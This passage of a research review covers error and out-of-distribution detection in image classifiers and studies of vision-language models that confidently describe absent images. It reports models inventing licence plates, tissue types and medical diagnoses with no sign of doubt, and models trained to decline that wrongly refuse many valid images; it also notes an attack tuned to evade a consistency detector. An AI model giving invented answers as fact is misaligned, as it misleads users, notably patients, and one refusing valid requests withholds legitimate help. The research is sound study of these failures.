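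Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested these scores on unusual versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ImageNet-A contains real, unaltered photographs that its creators kept because ResNet-50 networks had mislabelled them. The table shows the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones:

| Network and images | Softmax confidence | Highest logit | Energy |
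|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 82.4% | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-A | 55.4% | 54.0% | 51.7% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-R | 82.7% | 82.0% | 80.4% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-A | 68.4% | 64.4% | 61.4% |

On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's confidence distinguishes its mistakes from its correct answers only slightly better than chance. This is probably partly because the photographs were chosen to fool networks of that design. But the other four main networks also scored much lower on ImageNet-A (62.4% to 69.8%) than on ImageNet-R.

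### Adding a second signal

Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, looks for information in the network's features that softmax confidence has missed:

1. It takes the last hidden layer's features for training images that the network labelled correctly, finds the 512 directions in which they vary most, and removes those directions. They mostly separate the classes, which the softmax confidence already reflects.
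2. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from a new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles s_r and s_m, by comparing them with correctly labelled validation images.
4. It combines them as w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, with the weight w chosen on ordinary validation images.

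Across five networks and 77 altered or unusual image sets, CANARY's AUROC was at least as high as that of softmax confidence in 379 of 385 comparisons, but the gains were small. The average AUROC rose from 85.4% to 85.5% for the vision transformer and from 83.2% to 84.1% for EfficientNet-B4, which had the lowest average with softmax confidence. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 improved only from 55.4% to 55.6%. CANARY can't detect a mistake if the image's features look typical of the wrong class.

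Gogulapati's distance signal made detection worse. It used all the features, including those that softmax already reflects, and a simple regression set its weight from 1,000 images, only 76 of which were misclassified. Gogulapati suggests, but has not tested, that the distance added noise among the most confident answers, where the differences in confidence are tiny but informative. CANARY gives softmax confidence 70% to 95% of the weight, which limits how much a poor second signal can worsen detection.

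Another method tests slightly altered copies of the image, on the assumption that small changes should not alter a correct label. Kalita and Singh used six alterations: a two-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their score combines how often the label stays the same with how little the confidence changes. On ordinary test images, it detected mistakes less well than softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 81.9% against 87.6%, even though it needs seven runs of the network instead of one.

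They also explain why. Let γ be the lead of the highest logit over the runner-up, and Δ the list of changes in the logits when the image is altered. The label can flip only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

If the top logit leads its rival by 2, for example, the smallest change that can close the gap lowers the top logit by 1 and raises the rival by 1, so its length is √2. Whether the prediction flips therefore depends on the lead, which is already known, and on the size of the change in the logits. Among images with similar leads, the size of the change separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 51.5%, so the altered copies added almost no information beyond the lead.

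Comparing predictions on altered copies of an image can add information when something has distorted the original logits. On photographs with added noise, checking whether a blurred copy kept its label and confidence detected mistakes with an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the top logit's lead. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes probably depended on it. This is hard to use in practice, however. A detector that combined the altered-copy scores with confidence gained about 13 points when trained on labelled examples of the same noise, but only 0.9 points when trained on clean images.

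The copies also helped detect simple adversarial attacks. When the attacks changed images by at most two brightness levels out of 255, the consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 82.9%. Softmax confidence scored 37.0%, below chance, because the attack had made the networks more confident than they were on clean images. An attacker who also optimised for stable labels, with a limit of four levels, could lower the consistency score's AUROC to 9%, but the share of attacks that changed the label fell from 98% to 6%.

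### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues tried to lower confidence far from the training data by changing the training itself. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary labelled images, and the other half of noise. They make the noise from random pixels or from training images with shuffled pixels, then blur it and stretch its contrast. The simple version of their method penalises high confidence in these noise images. The stronger version, called ACET, borrows the inner search of adversarial training and penalises the most confident image it can find near each noise image z:

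$$L = L_{\text{images}} + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{|u_i-z_i|\le 0.3}\;\max_k\, \ln p_k(u)\right]$$

L_images is the usual cross-entropy, and u is the altered noise. With ten classes, the penalty is lowest, at −2.30, when every class gets 10%. These are the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| | Ordinary training | Noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on test photographs | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.4% |
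| Average confidence in test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Average confidence in noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Average confidence in adversarially altered noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Average confidence in house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Average confidence in CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on plain noise stopped the classifier from being confident about plain noise, but a search could still find nearby images that it classified with almost full confidence. ACET mostly fixed this without reducing accuracy. Both methods also helped with house numbers, which neither had used in training, but neither helped with CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images. Similarly, ACET only lowered a digit classifier's confidence on handwritten letters from 82.1% to 75.2%.

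ACET did not remove high confidence everywhere. Hein and colleagues' theorem still applies, and multiplying random noise by about 45 was enough to give the CIFAR-10 network 99.9% confidence, compared with a factor of 8 after ordinary training. They also searched for high-confidence images only within a limited distance of noise images, so the results don't show how well ACET would work on evolved patterns or nearly black images.

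Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich developed a related method, outlier exposure, at about the same time. It replaces the noise with a large collection of real photographs from outside the listed classes. Training on real photographs should prepare a classifier for unfamiliar photographs better than training on noise, but someone has to choose them. Hein and colleagues avoided that choice because they wanted a method that did not depend on a particular outlier collection.

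### Whether detectors answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that neither outlier exposure nor larger networks and datasets solve the underlying problem. A classifier that learns to distinguish cars from trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes a dog from either. If a dog has the features that the network uses to recognise trucks, the network will confidently classify it as a truck.

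One of the paper's experiments used a ResNet trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The features it computed for pictures of dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A standard score based on feature distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Another experiment tested how well any feature-based detector could do. For four ImageNet networks, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that a real detector doesn't have. Even this classifier could not fully distinguish ImageNet images from those in the hardest unfamiliar collection.

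Using only the most informative feature directions raised the distance score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions depended on which unfamiliar images the detector faced. For one vision transformer, the directions that worked best on one collection made detection worse on two others. This is a serious problem for anyone who must build a detector without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

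The paper acknowledges that these scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, as in the results that Pearce and colleagues collected. The scores can also be useful in practice even if they don't show where an image came from, because a user often needs to know only whether to accept a label. For example, it is sensible to reject an ambiguous digit even though it isn't out-of-distribution. But this defense doesn't cover the dog that looks like a cat to the network, because the features contain little warning that the label is wrong.

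### Declining to answer

A classifier with an abstention rule answers only when its score passes a threshold and leaves the remaining cases to a person or another system. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate, but leaves more images unanswered. Gogulapati's results on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images show how the cost grows when softmax confidence decides which ones to answer:

| Share of images answered | Errors among the answers | Error rate | Right answers lost per error avoided, compared with the row above |
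|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.1% | – |
| 90% | 283 | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 98 | 1.2% | 4.4 |
| 70% | 43 | 0.6% | 17 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.2% | 56 |

Refusing the least confident tenth of the images removes 60% of the errors but also discards 575 correct answers. Reducing the share of images answered from 70% to 50% removes only 35 more errors and discards another 1,965 correct answers. Eight errors remain among the most confident half, so removing every error would require refusing more than half of the images.

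Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee leaves more images unanswered. Gogulapati wanted to be 95% sure that at most 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, the chosen rule accepted answers for 84.8% of the test images, and 2.1% of those answers were wrong. With 250 labelled images, the share answered fell to 70.8%, because a smaller sample leaves more doubt about the true error rate. The rule based on feature distance alone could not meet the target with 250 images, so it rejected every answer.

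Such a guarantee holds only for images like those used to set the threshold. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's confidence hardly distinguishes correct answers from errors, so refusing to classify the images it is least confident about would remove correct answers at almost the same rate as errors.

A classifier can return several labels instead of refusing. Conformal prediction uses labelled images to choose how many labels to return, so that the list contains the true label with a set probability, on average over similar images. Akhavan Attar and colleagues tested this with a ResNet on CIFAR-100. With one standard method, the lists averaged 3.2 labels when they had to contain the true label 90% of the time, and 25.8 when the requirement was 99%. Using energy to adjust the length for each image reduced the 99% average to 22.9. Even a list of all 100 labels would not include a correct one for a brain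 scan, which belongs to none of the classes.

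## Confident answers about images that are not there

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and generates a text answer. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a learned projection converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The program places the converted lists before the question, and the language model predicts the answer one token at a time. Recognition is therefore done by a generator that has no fixed list of classes.

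If the image is missing, a language model can still continue the text from the question alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without any X-ray. They call a reply a mirage if it describes the absent image without any sign of doubt. The model makes up the whole image, whereas in an ordinary hallucination it might add a false detail to a real one.

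### Questions sent without a picture

The test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, from brain scans to licence plates. The models received only the questions. A reply counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base statements on the visual evidence, an instruction common in benchmark tests, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

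The replies were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave BYR 3342 as the number on a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. The model named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings or gave no answer. They wrote in the prompt that one image was attached, which probably made invented diagnoses more likely. But software that sends images to a model may add a similar statement, even after an upload has failed.

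### Benchmark scores without the images

Four models also answered the visual questions in six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The share varied from 60% to 99% between benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

These shares include lucky guesses. MMMU-Pro has university-level questions with four options each. GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% of them correctly with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would get 25% right, which is a third of GPT-5.1's score with images. GPT-5.1 scored 51 points above guessing with images and 23 points above guessing without them, so it kept 45% of its advantage over guessing.

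Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images on MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark, and gained another 39.9 points with them, according to counts by Asadi and colleagues. These results don't quite support their statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them.

Researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

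Since this model never received an X-ray, many of the answers must be predictable from the wording of the questions and options. This is the same kind of shortcut as the background in the pictures of land birds and water birds. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays, though the result doesn't show that the leading models ignore them. We can also learn little about radiologists from the result because, unlike the model, they had not first studied 100,000 of the benchmark's answers.

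Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. With three models, this left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, which uses microscope images, accuracy with images then fell from 61.5–68.8% to 15.4–23.2%. However, the procedure also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions. All three models had guessed wrong on the questions that remained, so some of the fall comes from the selection itself.

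### Why accuracy fell when the model had to guess

In another test, GPT-5.1 again had no images, but the instructions now told it that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two.

The questions contained the same clues in both conditions, so the model must have used them differently. Asadi and colleagues suggest that when told to guess, a model reasons cautiously from what the question states, but that when it behaves as though an image were present, it makes up a picture that fits the question, drawing on patterns from similar questions in its training data. They support this explanation with the finding that naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

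This explanation is plausible but untested. The comparison used one model and one wording, and the added sentences also asked for a written reason, which could have affected the answers. It still matters to benchmark designers, who commonly look for questions that can be answered without their image by telling a model to guess. That method will miss some of those questions.

### Looking for mirages inside the network

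A model might also ignore an image it has received. The reply alone can't show this, so Ben-Levi and colleagues compared replies with and without the image. They labelled a reply mirage-like if removing the image left the answer unchanged and the wording very similar, and non-mirage if the model, without the image, said it could not answer or needed to see an image. They reworded each question four times and paired a mirage-like reply with a non-mirage reply about the same image, so that the topic would not predict the label.

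The researchers then trained linear probes, which apply logistic regression to the activity values inside the network. When trained on the pairs from a single benchmark, the probes were right 65–75% of the time for the small model Ovis2.5-2B and 57–72% for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, compared with 50% for guessing. A naive Bayes classifier that used only the words of the replies did worse in every case, though on one benchmark the probe led by only 68.0% to 66.7%.

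Another probe used the difference between the activity with and without the image, and reached 97% accuracy. But the labels came from comparing the same two replies. Nearly identical replies should produce similar activity whatever caused them, so this figure is weaker evidence of a hidden mechanism than it seems.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions that contain few clues, and the researchers think its mirages are mostly of the second kind. Some results don't fit this proposal well. Training separate probes on questions that seem to need an image and questions that don't did not improve accuracy, and neither the vision encoder nor the projection contained a detectable signal.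 The researchers present the two kinds as a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the model's internal activity and observing the effect on its answers.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training loss. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores images has a higher cross-entropy than the best model that uses them, by

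$$H(A|Q) - H(A|Q,V)$$

Ignoring the image raises a model's average loss by the amount of information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the question's wording alone makes one of two answers 95% likely, and the image shows which is correct. Ignoring the image then adds only 0.20 to the average loss, compared with 0.69 if the two answers were equally likely. Training therefore does little to make a model use the image when the question already makes one answer very likely.

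Ordinary training data contain no examples with missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't depend on how a model handles them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model answers as if it had been given the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. This could explain the invented diseases, since people are more likely to collect and ask about medical images that show something wrong. Classifiers have a similar problem, because nothing in training penalises them for confidently labelling images very unlike those they were trained on.

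Their remedy, TIDE, first trains the projection to match each question with the correct image among five candidates. It then fine-tunes the language model on each question with four different images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The model is trained to answer normally when given the right image and to refuse when given any of the other three.

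In 15 training runs on ten open models, the share of black and wrong images that led to mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. These are the averages over four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Image shown | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, other field | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same field | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

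The last row shows the share of valid images that the model wrongly declined, which ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs. In one run on another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of valid images. The mirage rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the replies flagged more mirages than human annotators did.

The refusals had to be tied to the image. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the mirage rate at 77%. Adding only black images to the normal examples eliminated mirages on black images, but the model still produced them for 92% of wrong images. Retraining against fooling images had a similar limit, since the ImageNet network in that experiment learned to recognise one style of pattern. But TIDE carried over to new subjects. When one field at a time was left out of training, the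 mirage rate on that field averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when training included all of them.

A missing image is easier to deal with because ordinary software can check for one before the model runs. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) proposes substituting a black image, which a simple check of pixel variation then rejects. A genuine image of the right kind that belongs to a different question, such as another patient's scan, is harder to deal with, and TIDE helped least with such images.

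### Models released since the summer

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, removed the images from 1,116 questions about laboratory results and gave them to 28 models, including several released in autumn 2026. They counted how often a model pointed out that the image was missing and withheld an answer. The overall rate was 9.2%, but the models differed widely:

| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without | Declined because the image was missing |
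|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |

Claude's accuracy with images is low partly because it refused 500 of the questions or its safety filters blocked the answers. OpenAI's models have improved, since GPT-5.5 declined to answer 13.1% of the time, while Google's and Anthropic's newest models still almost never declined.

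These rates understate how often models notice that an image is missing, because the models were prompted to answer, and a guess with a warning counted as an answer. The accuracy column also penalises declining, as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised for rewarding guesses. GPT-6 Astra was right on about 38% of the questions it answered, and Gemini 4 Argon on 32%.

Recent models can also describe things that are missing from an image they have received. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar, and asked models and people whether the part was visible. In October 2026, nine models correctly answered "not visible" for only 40–70% of the 452 edited photographs, while people did so for 98%. On the original photographs, the models were right 94–100% of the time.

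Luo and colleagues also trained a linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B, and the probe separated edited photographs from originals better than the model's own answers did. The network may therefore encode that a part is missing without using that information in its answer. The probe could also have been detecting traces of the editing.

### Fixed lists and free answers

Mirages resemble the confident labels that classifiers give to fooling images, because in both cases the system answers as though its input showed what the answer describes. An ordinary classifier can't decline to answer, since softmax divides 100% of the probability among its listed classes. But a vision-language model can write "I don't see an image", and GPT-6 Astra replied that way to almost half of the laboratory questions. So a fixed list of labels can't fully explain why systems answer when they should not.

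*SalArt-VQA* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions without the images and added the option "no image was provided". GPT-5.4 chose that option every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it only 32.1% of the time.

The two kinds of error also involve different kinds of confidence. A classifier's confidence is a probability, whereas Asadi and colleagues judged confidence from the wording of a reply. A reply can sound certain even if the model gave it a low probability. Across 200 runs with the same prompt, Gemini 3 Pro gave a range of diagnoses for the same absent image. Its probability was therefore spread over several diagnoses, but a user who asked once would get a single definite answer. Asking several times could reveal some mirages, but not those in which the model invents the same finding every time.
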